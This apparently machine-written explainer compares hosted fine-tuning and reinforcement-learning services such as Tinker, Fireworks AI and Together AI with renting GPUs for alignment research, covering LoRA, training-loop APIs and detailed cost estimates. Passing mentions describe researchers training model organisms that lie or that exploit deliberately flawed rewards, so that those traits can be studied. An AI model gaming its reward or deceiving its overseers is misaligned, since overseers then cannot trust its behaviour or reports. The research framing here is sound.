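# Hosted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning services for open-weight models as a substitute for owning GPUs in alignment research

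## What do hosted training services do, and what does the researcher still write?

A hosted training service trains a language model on the provider's computers, following instructions the customer sends over the internet. The customer supplies data, specifies what the model should learn, and gets back a trained model. In the simple form, which has existed for years, the customer uploads a file and waits. Since October 2025, several companies have also sold a more flexible form, in which the researcher's own program decides what happens at every step and the provider does the heavy computation. The best known is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, started in 2025. Fireworks AI and Together AI, whose main business is running published models for paying customers, sell close equivalents.

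Hosted training services are useful for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because so much of that research now involves training models. For example, a researcher who wants to test whether an auditing method can catch a dishonest model usually has to make one first. A model deliberately trained to show an unwanted trait, so that researchers can study that trait, is called a model organism. This training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many multiplications at once. Large AI companies own hundreds of thousands of them, while a university group may share a handful with other departments, and an independent researcher often has a single gaming card or nothing.

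Researchers can lack engineering support as well as hardware. PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) says that the infrastructure for reinforcement learning often takes more effort than the research question. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that before Tinker, a group that wanted to customise a model had to hire an infrastructure team, find GPUs, set up software libraries and debug failed runs. Both organisations were announcing their own solutions, but the complaint is common, and it applies most to a group of three people with no engineer.

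### Terms

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for using them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its maker has also published the data and code. Examples include the Qwen models from Alibaba, Kimi from Moonshot and Llama from Meta. A training run's base model is the model it starts from. Many developers, including Thinking Machines Lab, also use "base" for a model that has learned from raw text but has had no chat tuning. "Pretrained-only model" is a less confusing name for that.

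Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Each generated answer, or whole episode if the task has several turns, is called a rollout. Both methods lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the researcher wants. The gradient records how a slight change in each trainable parameter would change the loss.

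A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. A token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a logprob of −4.61. The logprob of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Activations are the vectors that the model computes inside its layers while it processes text. Researchers who study how a model arrives at its output work with activations. Most training methods need only logprobs, and hosted services have developed to meet the needs of training.

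### Low-rank adaptation

Full-parameter training, which updates every weight of the model, takes far more memory than merely running it. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, has to keep several extra numbers for each parameter. Most hosted training avoids this burden with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model fixed and trains two small matrices beside each large one. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

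W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has n rows and n columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. The product BA can express only changes of rank r or lower, a small part of what full-parameter training could change in W. The constant α scales the change, and dividing by r keeps its strength roughly steady when the researcher tries a different rank. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. The trained matrices together are the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives the formula without the scaling factor, as W + BA, and lists 32 as Tinker's default rank.

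A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a common size in models of about 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, and full-parameter training adjusts all of them. At rank 32, LoRA trains only B and A, which have 4096 × 32 entries each, or 262,144 together, one sixty-fourth as many. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* estimates that a model of 7 billion parameters that needs more than 60 gigabytes of GPU memory for full-parameter training might need 16 to 20 with LoRA.

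Thinking Machines Lab holds that LoRA matches full-parameter training in RL, even at small ranks, and in SFT on small and medium datasets, but falls behind once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. As a very rough rule, the company recommends at least as many adapter parameters as answer tokens in the data. For Qwen3-8B, a rank-32 adapter on every weight matrix in every layer has about 87 million parameters. A small model-organism experiment with 6,000 answers of 500 tokens each has 3 million answer tokens, far fewer than the adapter has parameters. LoRA also needs a higher learning rate (the size of each update), typically 20 to 100 times that of full-parameter training. A researcher who reuses the learning rate from a published full-parameter recipe may wrongly conclude that LoRA does not work.

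Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* is less favourable to LoRA, arguing that full-parameter training can change behaviour in ways that adapters cannot. Tinker trains only with LoRA and Fireworks AI sells both methods, so each company's view favours what it sells. When a published alignment result came from full-parameter training, a LoRA version is best treated as a related experiment rather than a replication until someone has run both.

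### Three levels of service

Renting GPUs is the oldest arrangement and gives the researcher the most freedom. A cloud company provides a machine for as long as the researcher pays for it. The researcher has to install the training software, distribute the model across the GPUs and restart anything that crashes, but can read or change any value in the machine's memory.

A managed job takes much less work but gives the researcher much less control. The customer uploads a data file, picks a base model and a few settings, and later collects a trained model. With Together AI's fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a file of examples using a few lines of Python, then chooses between SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. LoRA is the default, and full-parameter training is an option. The customer can follow the loss while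 the job runs, then download the model or have Together AI serve it. Fireworks AI's managed training accepts the same kinds of data and adds a form of RL for which the customer writes a reward function. Amazon Bedrock, a service for using and customising models, follows the same pattern with data that the customer keeps in Amazon's storage.

In all of these, the provider runs the training loop, which repeatedly reads a batch, computes gradients and updates the weights. A researcher who wants to change the reward halfway through, mix two losses, or stop every fifty steps to test whether the model has begun to lie can do so only if the provider offers a setting for it. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article about Tinker's launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguished Tinker from several companies that already fine-tuned models on customers' data but did not give customers control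 of the loop.

A training-loop API gives that control back. The provider offers the individual operations of a training run as functions that the researcher calls from a Python script. According to the overview in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the script runs on a machine with no GPU, and the researcher can switch models by changing one string in it. The researcher still writes the data preparation, reward and evaluations, and chooses the loss and the order of operations. The provider splits the model across GPUs, schedules the work and recovers from hardware failures.

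### One step of supervised fine-tuning

Tinker has four main functions. `sample` generates text, `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights, and `save_state` saves a copy of the trained weights (a checkpoint), with or without the optimiser's state. SFT needs all of them except `sample`.

Fireworks AI's *Quickstart* uses a one-example dataset in which a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant replies that it is Paris. The script runs the model's tokenizer on the researcher's own machine to convert this exchange into token numbers. It then gives each token a weight, 0 in the question and 1 in the answer, so that the model learns to produce the answer and not the question. The tokens and their weights make up one training item.

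The call to `forward_backward` sends a batch of these items, with the name of a loss, to the provider. Token numbers are no disguise, since anyone with the public tokenizer can turn them back into text, and the provider therefore receives the training data in readable form, batch by batch. On the provider's GPUs the trainer (the program that computes gradients) runs the model forward over the tokens and finds the logprob of each one given those before it. The standard SFT loss, cross-entropy, is the weighted sum

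L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and wₜ its weight. The loss is small when the model already gives the example answer a high probability. The trainer then runs backward through the model and computes the gradient of L with respect to every entry of A and B.

The service returns the loss and the outputs of the forward pass to the researcher. Thinking Machines Lab's reference for these functions, *TrainingClient*, also lists gradients among the returns, but `optim_step` takes no gradients as input and applies the ones the service has accumulated. The open-source project AgentScope has published sample output from a server with the same calls. It contains a loss of 2.345 and a gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) of 0.123, but no gradient for any single parameter. A researcher who wants a larger batch can call `forward_backward` several times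 before the update.

When the researcher calls `optim_step`, their machine sends only a few settings, chiefly the learning rate. The service updates the adapter and returns a confirmation. Tinker's usual optimiser is Adam, in the version PyTorch provides as AdamW, but with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) off by default. Small differences like this can cause mistakes when a researcher reuses settings from a paper.

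`save_state` sends a name and returns an address. The weights themselves stay in the provider's storage, with an expiry date anywhere from one hour to ten years ahead, or none. A researcher who later resumes from such a checkpoint can restore the optimiser's running averages along with the weights, or start the optimiser afresh. A separate function exports the weights in a format that other software can read. Stripped of the data preparation, the whole run is a few lines:

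```python
for batch in batches:
    grad = client.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    step = client.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
    grad.result()   # wait for the loss
    step.result()   # wait for the update
client.save_state("final")
```

The researcher can also write the loss as a function of the logprobs. The service then returns the logprobs to the researcher's script, which computes the loss and, according to Fireworks AI, sends gradients to the hosted trainer.

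### One step of reinforcement learning

RL adds a second program on the provider's side, the sampler, which generates text from the same weights that the trainer updates. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* reduces one RL step to five calls: sample, score, compute gradients, update, and copy the new weights to the sampler. The researcher writes the scoring function, and the other four calls run on the provider's GPUs.

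1. The script asks the service to make the current weights available for sampling. Almost nothing travels in either direction, because the weights are already with the provider.
2. `sample` sends the tokens of a prompt, the number of answers the researcher wants, and settings such as the maximum length and the temperature (how random the choice of tokens should be). The rollouts return as tokens, with the logprob that the sampler gave each of them.
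3. The script scores every rollout. This happens on the researcher's machine, or wherever the researcher's code sends the text: a comparison with the right answer, a set of software tests, another model acting as judge.
4. The script turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse a rollout was than its siblings. In GRPO, a popular method, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
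5. `forward_backward` sends the rollouts back to the provider with their advantages and their original logprobs. The loss returns, with some statistics.
6. `optim_step` updates the adapter, as in SFT.

The simplest form of the loss, given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, multiplies each rollout's summed logprob by its advantage, averages over the rollouts and negates the result. Lowering this loss makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The original logprobs are needed because the model may have changed since it generated the rollouts. Many methods calculate the ratio of each token's current probability to its original one, and limit that ratio so that no single update changes the model too much. In the code that accompanies Together AI's *RL Training*, the limit is 0.2, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability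 has moved about 20% in the direction the advantage favours.

Tasks with several turns work the same way, but with more exchanges between the service and the researcher's script. Together AI generates each model turn. The script then uses a sandbox the researcher chooses to run any tool the model called, and sends the result back as input for the next turn.

Alignment researchers benefit from keeping the reward code on their own systems because the reward is often what they are studying. A researcher may deliberately build a flawed reward to see whether the model learns to exploit the flaw and whether that behavior spreads to other tasks. No provider has to approve or see this code. According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Training*, reward functions, reward models and environments can all stay on the customer's systems. The provider does see the rollouts and the advantages the code assigns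 to them.

The researcher may also have to pay for the computing that rewards require. Together AI treats rewards and environments as the customer's own code. A rule that checks a number runs on a laptop, but a reward model with several billion parameters needs its own GPU or a paid hosting service. A researcher without GPUs should account for that expense before choosing an experiment.

### Many adapters on one base model

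Besides saving memory within a run, LoRA lets customers share the base model. Every Tinker customer who trains Qwen3-8B starts from the same W, and no customer's run changes it. The provider can therefore load W once, pass many customers' tokens through it together, and apply each customer's own (α/r)BA separately. The saving grows with the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills two terabytes, so holding the weights alone takes 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A hundred customers can share those GPUs, which would be far too many to dedicate to one small experiment.

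Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes how Tinker shares machines among customers. A new run joins a pool of machines that work in lock-step. In each "clock cycle", the pool performs one round of gradient computation and one round of updates for several adapters at once, often from several customers. A lone researcher with a small batch would leave rented GPUs mostly idle, and entirely idle while a slow reward function ran. In the pool, other customers' work fills those gaps, and each customer pays only for the computation they use. Models often learn more from each example when batches are small, and the researcher doesn't have to enlarge them just to keep the hardware busy.

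Sharing adds waiting time. A small batch takes as long per step as a large one, because both have to wait for the cycle to finish. If a script sends `forward_backward` and waits for the result before sending `optim_step`, the next cycle has already started, so the update moves to the one after and a single training step uses three cycles. A script that sends both requests together, as the one above does, needs only one cycle, and it can send the next batch early so that no cycle is left empty. Thinking Machines Lab also warns customers against setting their own time limits on requests. A request that usually takes a minute can take much longer when the system is busy, and a script that cancels and resubmits it may make no progress.

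Services differ in how customers share hardware. Like Tinker, the serverless option of Fireworks AI runs an always-on shared pool, bills per token, doesn't charge for idle GPUs, and limits how fast each account can send requests. Together Post-Training instead reserves GPUs for one customer and bills for every minute they are available, including idle time, until an automatic stop after an hour without activity. The customer can share the reservation among its own experiments, with up to five adapter sessions for the model GLM-5.3-Flash. This suits a group that wants to compare five rewards or datasets side by side, but a student with one small run pays for the whole reservation.

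Full-parameter training rules out this kind of sharing because every customer ends up with a different W. Each customer has to reserve dedicated hardware and pay for it by time. Fireworks AI used 64 Nvidia B200 GPUs for full-parameter training of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model.

### The providers, October 2025 to December 2026

Tinker opened in October 2025 to customers from a waiting list, with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement of 12 December 2025 ended the waiting list and added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking and two Qwen models that accept images. In Tinker's first year, the company added more than 20 models, among them its own Inkling in July 2026, and retired many, including every Llama model. By October 2026, the list in its *Models & Pricing* ranged from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to Kimi-K3.1-Pro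 with 2.8 trillion, and still included two pretrained-only Qwen models.

Fireworks AI released a preview of its training platform in 2026, offering managed jobs, a training-loop API, and an automated agent that handles training from a description of the task. It announced the API's general release later that year. Anyone with an account can use serverless LoRA training, but customers who want dedicated hardware must first talk to the company, according to small print under the announcement. Customers can also upload a base model if it corresponds to one on Hugging Face, which could matter to a researcher starting from someone else's model organism. A group that already has a trainer can pay Fireworks AI just to generate rollouts.

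Together AI had sold managed jobs for longer. In the summer of 2026 it announced a closed beta for what it called custom training, with both LoRA and full-parameter RL. Releasebot's *Together AI Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's change log, lists the open release under 13 October 2026, and Plushcap's *Together AI Blog* dates the main announcement to 19 October.

Fireworks AI and Together AI both adopted Tinker's interface, and both describe their offerings as Tinker-compatible. The example script from Fireworks AI imports Thinking Machines Lab's own `tinker` package. A researcher can therefore move a training script from one provider to another without rewriting the method, but some of the code has to change. On Fireworks AI's dedicated hardware, for instance, the script must also name a "training shape", a preset combination of model, context length and GPU type. Together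 AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a training server, xorl, with largely the same calls and an address that the user can set, so a group that acquires GPUs later may be able to keep much of its code.

Several smaller or newer services compete with these three:

- Baseten, a company that hosts models, has a training-loop API named Loops. Baseten bills by the token or for dedicated GPUs and lets customers download checkpoints. Baseten also supports Tinker's client, but one of its own extras, the logprobs of the most likely alternative tokens, works only in the native version.
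- Prime Intellect runs the loop itself and reads the settings from a short configuration file: the model, the number of steps, the batch size, the rollouts per example. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* covers 13 models, from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, with a price per token for each.
- HPC-AI uses the same function names as Tinker. In HPC-AI's *TrainingClient API Reference* the forward pass supports only the cross-entropy loss.
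- Oumi sets some of its prices by model size, and charges by the GPU-hour for on-policy distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's judgement of its own rollouts.
- Weights & Biases, a maker of software for tracking experiments, launched a service named Serverless RL in October 2025 with its parent company, the cloud provider CoreWeave.

The table shows what the three main providers said they offered in early December 2026. Whether full-parameter training is available depends on the model as well as the service.

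| Provider and service | LoRA or full-parameter | Custom loss | Billing unit | Weight download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, Tinker | LoRA only | Yes | Token | Yes |
| Fireworks AI, Training API, serverless | LoRA only | Yes | Token | Yes (adapter) |
| Fireworks AI, Training API, dedicated | Both | Yes | GPU-hour | Yes for adapters |
| Together AI, Post-Training | Both | Yes | GPU-minute | Yes |
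| Together AI, Fine-Tuning (managed jobs) | Both | No, SFT or DPO | Training token | Yes |

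## How much does a hosted run cost compared with renting GPUs?

Small supervised runs on hosted services are cheap. In November 2026, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a few thousand short examples cost less than a dollar on Tinker. An RL run could cost from about a hundred dollars to tens of thousands, depending mainly on the model and the length of its answers. Rented GPUs can cost less per token while they are busy, but the researcher also pays for the hours they sit idle.

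### What the customer pays for

Tinker and the serverless option of Fireworks AI charge by the token, with a separate rate, or meter, for each kind of work:

- Prefill covers the prompt tokens that the sampler reads before it generates anything.
- Cached prefill is a lower rate for prompt tokens that the sampler has already processed and still holds in memory, as when sixteen rollouts start from the same prompt.
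- Sample covers the tokens that the model generates.
- Train covers the tokens that pass through `forward_backward`.
- Storage covers saved checkpoints, by size and time.

In RL, the customer pays for each generated token twice, at the sample rate when the model generates it and at the train rate when the script sends it back for training. In SFT, the customer pays the train rate for the question as well as the answer, because the trainer has to process the question's tokens even though they have a weight of 0 in the loss.

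The table lists Thinking Machines Lab's mid-November 2026 rates for seven of Tinker's models, in dollars per million tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Prefill | Cached prefill | Sample | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 8B | 0.195 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 9B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.807 | 1.463 |
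| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 5B | 0.33 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | 0.6975 | 0.1395 | 5.595 | 4.103 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 1.65 | 0.33 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8T | 104B | 6.00 | 1.20 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

The company says it prices mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, by their active parameters. This explains why GPT-OSS-120B costs less than a fifth as much to train as Qwen3.8-27B, which is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. But Qwen3.5-397B-A17B costs more than four times as much to train as Inkling 2 Small, even though both use 17 billion parameters per token. A group on a tight budget therefore has a reason to choose Inkling, the company's own model, even if it wants to build on a result from a different model.

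The rates in Fireworks' *Serverless Training*, from late 2026, match Tinker's exactly for some models and differ widely for others. Each cell in the next table gives the prefill, sample and train rates in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Tinker | Fireworks AI, serverless |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 0.60 / 3.60 / 4.98 | 0.60 / 3.60 / 4.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6975 / 5.595 / 4.103 | 1.86 / 5.595 / 4.103 |
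| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.84 / 2.11 / 5.58 | 2.96 / 7.41 / 8.89 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 6.00 / 25.00 / 32.00 | 2.40 / 12.00 / 25.00 |

Fireworks AI charges less than Tinker for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and more for GLM-5.3-Flash. The lowest training rate in its serverless pool is $2.14, for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which is nearly five times what Tinker charges for Qwen3-8B.

Together AI bills for reserved GPUs by the minute and charges nothing for queueing, startup or shutdown. The customer sees the hourly price of a configuration before creating it. An SFT run needs no sampler, so it reserves fewer GPUs than an RL run on the same model.

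Weights & Biases charges for the tokens that the model reads and generates during rollouts, and for storage beyond a free allowance, according to its *W&B Training Pricing*. Training itself is free during the public preview, but the company will set a price for it at general release, so a budget based on preview pricing may run out before the project ends.

### A supervised run

Suppose a researcher has 4,100 examples averaging 400 tokens, question included, and trains on each one once. The number of training tokens is

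4,100 × 400 = 1,640,000

The run costs $0.72 on Qwen3-8B, at $0.44 per million tokens. The same data costs $1.21 on GPT-OSS-120B, $6.73 on Qwen3.8-27B and $52.48 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Fireworks AI would charge $41.00 for the Kimi run. Three passes over the data triple each figure, and repeating the run with several random seeds multiplies it by the number of seeds.

Testing a trained model can add a substantial fraction of the cost of training it. Generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each costs $0.30 on Qwen3-8B and $12.50 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, plus a small charge for processing the questions.

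Real projects also include failed runs. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) describes a published tutorial that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples for four epochs (passes over the data). Including failed runs, it took about three hours and used about $25 of credit. At the pre-July 2026 rate of $0.40 per million tokens, $25 pays for 62.5 million training tokens, or roughly 2,200 per example in each epoch. Longer examples and failed runs can make a project cost thirty times as much as the small run above, but the total is still small.

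### A reinforcement learning run

RL costs more because the model has to write its own training data. Take GPT-OSS-120B, trained for 100 steps with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The run produces

100 × 64 × 16 = 102,400 rollouts

If each prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 1,000, the trainer processes 1,200 tokens per rollout. The table shows the cost at November 2026 rates for answers of this length and for answers ten times as long.

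| Meter | Rate per million | 1,000-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | $0.33 | 20.48M tokens, $6.76 | 20.48M tokens, $6.76 |
| Sample | $0.84 | 102.4M tokens, $86.02 | 1,024M tokens, $860.16 |
| Train | $0.737 | 122.88M tokens, $90.56 | 1,044.48M tokens, $769.78 |
| Total | | $183.34 | $1,636.70 |

The bill grows almost in proportion to the length of the model's outputs, and long outputs are common. Thinking Machines Lab classes GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model, which always writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Researchers can switch off the chain of thought in the models the company calls hybrid, including Qwen3-8B. Short outputs may be enough to test whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward, but researchers who want to know whether the chain of thought reveals the exploit have to budget for the longer outputs.

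The choice of model affects the cost just as much. With 1,000-token answers, the same run would cost about $120 on Qwen3-8B and $6,615 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. With 10,000-token answers, the Kimi run would cost $59,146 on Tinker and $38,449 on Fireworks AI.

Cache discounts reduce the total cost of this example by less than 3%. The prefill charge falls from $6.76 to $1.69 if the sampler reads each prompt once at the full rate and from the cache the other fifteen times.

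Prompt tokens matter much more when a task has several turns, because the sampler has to read the whole conversation again before each one. Suppose an episode begins with a 200-token prompt and has ten turns. In each turn the model writes 500 tokens and, except after the last, a tool returns another 500. Over the episode, the sampler reads 47,000 prompt tokens and generates 5,000. For 102,400 such episodes on GPT-OSS-120B, processing the prompts (prefill) would cost $1,588 without a cache, and sampling would cost $430. If only the original prompt and the new tool output count as uncached, prefill falls to $445. Fireworks AI tells customers to have their scripts send the same identifier with every request in an episode so that the service can reuse the cached part.

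### The break-even formula

To compare a token price with a rented GPU, the researcher converts the hourly rent into a cost per million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

For a cluster, the hourly price is the total rent for all its GPUs, and the speed is the whole cluster's speed. Training and sampling run at different speeds, so each needs its own calculation. If the GPUs do useful work for only a fraction u of the rented time, the researcher divides the cost per token by u, so leaving them idle half the time doubles that cost.

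GPU rental prices vary too much for the formula to use a single figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October 2026 prices for Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for training. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found prices from $1.49 at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. The cheapest offers may not suit a long run on several machines. Prices were also changing, and late in 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers.

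### Renting for a small model

Huynh claims that, for small models, Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as renting the GPU time. Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out GPUs, so the claim is worth checking. Huynh's example is a LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model using one A100, an older Nvidia GPU that Beam rented out for $1.30 an hour in July 2026. Huynh assumes that the GPU can train on 14 million tokens an hour. At that speed, renting it would cost $0.093 per million tokens, compared with the $0.40 that Tinker then charged for Qwen3-8B.

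That makes Tinker 4.3 times as expensive, or 4.7 times at the November rate of $0.44. Huynh says elsewhere in the article that it is four to five times as expensive, which fits the example better than "two to four".

The weak point is the speed, which Huynh assumed rather than measured. For each token, the forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about two more to carry the gradient back through the fixed weights. LoRA avoids most of the further work of computing gradients for the weights themselves. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 32 billion operations per token. The A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, enough for about 9,750 tokens. Huynh's figure is 40% of that maximum, which well-tuned training code can reach. A script that pads short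 examples to a fixed length, or leaves the GPU idle while it loads data, will be much slower.

The next table shows how fast a rented GPU must train to match Tinker's price of $0.44. By the same reasoning, the H100's maximum speed is about 30,900 tokens a second.

| GPU and price per hour | Tokens per second needed | Share of the GPU's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| A100 at Beam, July 2026, $1.30 | 821 | 8% |
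| H100, transaction index, October 2026, $2.74 | 1,730 | 6% |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026, $3.53 | 2,229 | 7% |
| H100, prepaid at Amazon, October 2026, $5.97 | 3,769 | 12% |

These thresholds are low. At the transaction price, Tinker costs two to four times as much as a rented H100 if the researcher's code reaches 11 to 22% of the GPU's maximum, and about seven times as much if it reaches 40%. Huynh's claim is therefore reasonable for a GPU that is training all the time, and a skilled group could save more by renting than the claim suggests.

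The comparison also depends on how much of the rental time is spent training. Huynh estimates that Tinker is usually cheaper when the GPU is in use less than 40 to 50% of the time, but the article's figures imply a lower threshold of 21% ($0.093 divided by $0.44). At that threshold, somebody who rents the A100 around the clock would need to train for about 35 hours a week before it beat Tinker on price. A group running long sweeps of experiments can train that much. For a student who trains for an hour and then spends two days reading the outputs, Tinker would be cheaper unless they shut the machine down after each run and set it up again later.

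For small runs, set-up can cost more than training. At Huynh's speed, the 1.64-million-token supervised run would take seven minutes and use $0.15 of GPU time. But if the researcher first spends an hour installing software and downloading the model, that hour adds $1.30, and Tinker is cheaper at $0.72. Renting becomes cheaper overall if the researcher does at least three such runs in the same session.

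Labour costs more than either. If a researcher whose time is worth $50 an hour takes two days to get a reliable training script working, that comes to $800. The rented A100 saves about $0.35 per million tokens, so it would have to train on 2.3 billion tokens, the equivalent of 1,400 of these supervised runs, to recover that expense. For somebody who already has a working script, renting may be both cheaper and easier, because they would have to spend time adapting the script to Tinker's functions.

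### Renting for a large model

Large models raise the minimum amount of hardware a researcher must rent. In the RL example, GPT-OSS-120B takes up 234 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the trainer needs three 80-gigabyte GPUs and the sampler needs another three. A standard machine with eight H100s can hold both copies. It costs $21.92 an hour at the transaction price, so the $183 that Tinker charges would cover 8.4 hours.

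To finish in that time, the machine would have to generate about 3,400 tokens and train on about 4,100 every second. The model uses only 5 billion parameters per token, so well-tuned software should be able to exceed those speeds. However, RL runs pause often. The trainer waits for the slowest rollout in each batch, and both programs wait if the reward function is slow. If a run crashes and the machine sits idle for 14 hours overnight, the idle time costs $307, more than the whole hosted run.

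Kimi-K3.1-Pro is much harder to run on rented GPUs. At two bytes each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, the memory of 70 H100s. In machines of eight, that means renting nine machines, or 72 GPUs. A working run would need more, because this leaves almost no memory for activations. At the transaction price, 72 GPUs cost $197 an hour. IntuitionLabs lists Amazon's prepaid Capacity Blocks at $47.757 an hour per eight-GPU machine, which comes to $430 an hour for nine.

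At $197 an hour, the cluster has to train on about 1,700 tokens a second to match Tinker's price of $32 per million tokens. That takes only 1% of the GPUs' combined peak arithmetic throughput. Splitting an MoE model across nine machines leaves much of that capacity unused, because the machines have to exchange data in every layer, but a well-run cluster could still train a model this large for less than Tinker charges.

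Few alignment researchers could take advantage of this. At the break-even speed, the supervised run on Kimi-K3.1-Pro would last 16 minutes. If loading the weights and testing the set-up took an hour, that hour would cost nearly four times as much as the $52 hosted run. Compressing the weights to four bits per parameter would reduce the cluster to three machines, at about $66 an hour, but renting still wouldn't be worthwhile for a single run. The decision is closer for the $6,615 RL run. A week of an engineer's time at $50 an hour, plus twenty hours of debugging on the 72-GPU cluster, would cost about $5,900 before any useful training. A second or third run of that size would begin to justify the expense, if the group has an engineer who can do this work.

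Huynh, despite working for a competitor, also recommends Tinker for very large MoE models, because its price includes the work of connecting many machines and recovering from their failures.

With Together AI's reservations, the provider does the set-up, as with Tinker, but the customer pays for idle time, as with rented GPUs. Together AI argues that a reservation costs less than paying per token once a customer generates enough rollouts at the same time, but the chart it uses to illustrate this has no numbers. A researcher can test the argument by putting the quoted hourly price and the speed of a short trial run into the formula. Several LoRA experiments can share a reservation at the same hourly price, so a sweep over five learning rates might pass the break-even point when a single run would not.

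### Charges outside the headline rate

The rates in the first table are for Tinker's standard context length (the maximum number of tokens in one sequence), which is 32,000 or 64,000 for most models. Longer contexts raise only the train rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rises from $0.737 at 32,000 tokens to $2.33 at 128,000. A researcher who picked the longer version as a precaution would pay $379 for the RL run with 1,000-token answers, about twice as much as necessary. The increase is proportionally smaller for Qwen3.8-27B, whose train rate goes from $4.103 to $7.46 at 256,000 tokens. Fireworks AI charges $4.103 for the same model at up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the newest models on Tinker, including Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GLM-5.3, are available only in the long version.

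Forward passes that compute no gradient can also be expensive, because Thinking Machines Lab bills their tokens at the full train rate when they run through the training client. Researchers use these passes to measure loss on held-out examples. Checking 1,000 examples of 400 tokens each at twenty points during a run takes 8 million tokens, which costs $3.52 on Qwen3-8B and $256 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. In both cases, that is nearly five times the cost of the supervised run itself. Custom losses also add an extra pass.

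Storage usually costs little. According to Thinking Machines' *What's new*, each organisation can store up to 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints on Tinker for free, whichever limit it reaches first. More space requires a paid plan and costs $0.10 per gigabyte per month. The company meters it in gigabyte-hours (*tinker.types.StorageBillingEvent*), so deleting a checkpoint early saves money.

With small models, a free account reaches the limit on the number of checkpoints before it reaches the storage limit. A rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B takes up roughly 0.17 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, without the optimiser's state. A study of how a trait develops might save twenty such adapters from each of twenty runs. Those 400 files would take up about 70 gigabytes and cost at most $7 a month to store, but the free plan allows only a quarter as many checkpoints. When a free account reaches either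 limit, the session saves one last checkpoint and stops, so it is worth checking the count before leaving a long run overnight.

Fireworks AI did not charge for checkpoint storage in late 2026, but it keeps the checkpoints needed to resume training for only about 30 days. It also limits each account to eight simultaneous runs by default, and fewer for some models, which may delay researchers. A finished run counts toward the limit until the customer deletes the session or it expires.

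### Price changes during 2026

Token prices changed enough within a year to disrupt a research budget. Tinker was free at launch and began charging in November 2025. Huynh reports that on 17 July 2026 most prefill and sample rates rose by about 50% and train rates by about 10%. Thinking Machines Lab attributed the increases to the rising cost of computing. The cost of RL rose most because RL generates so much text.

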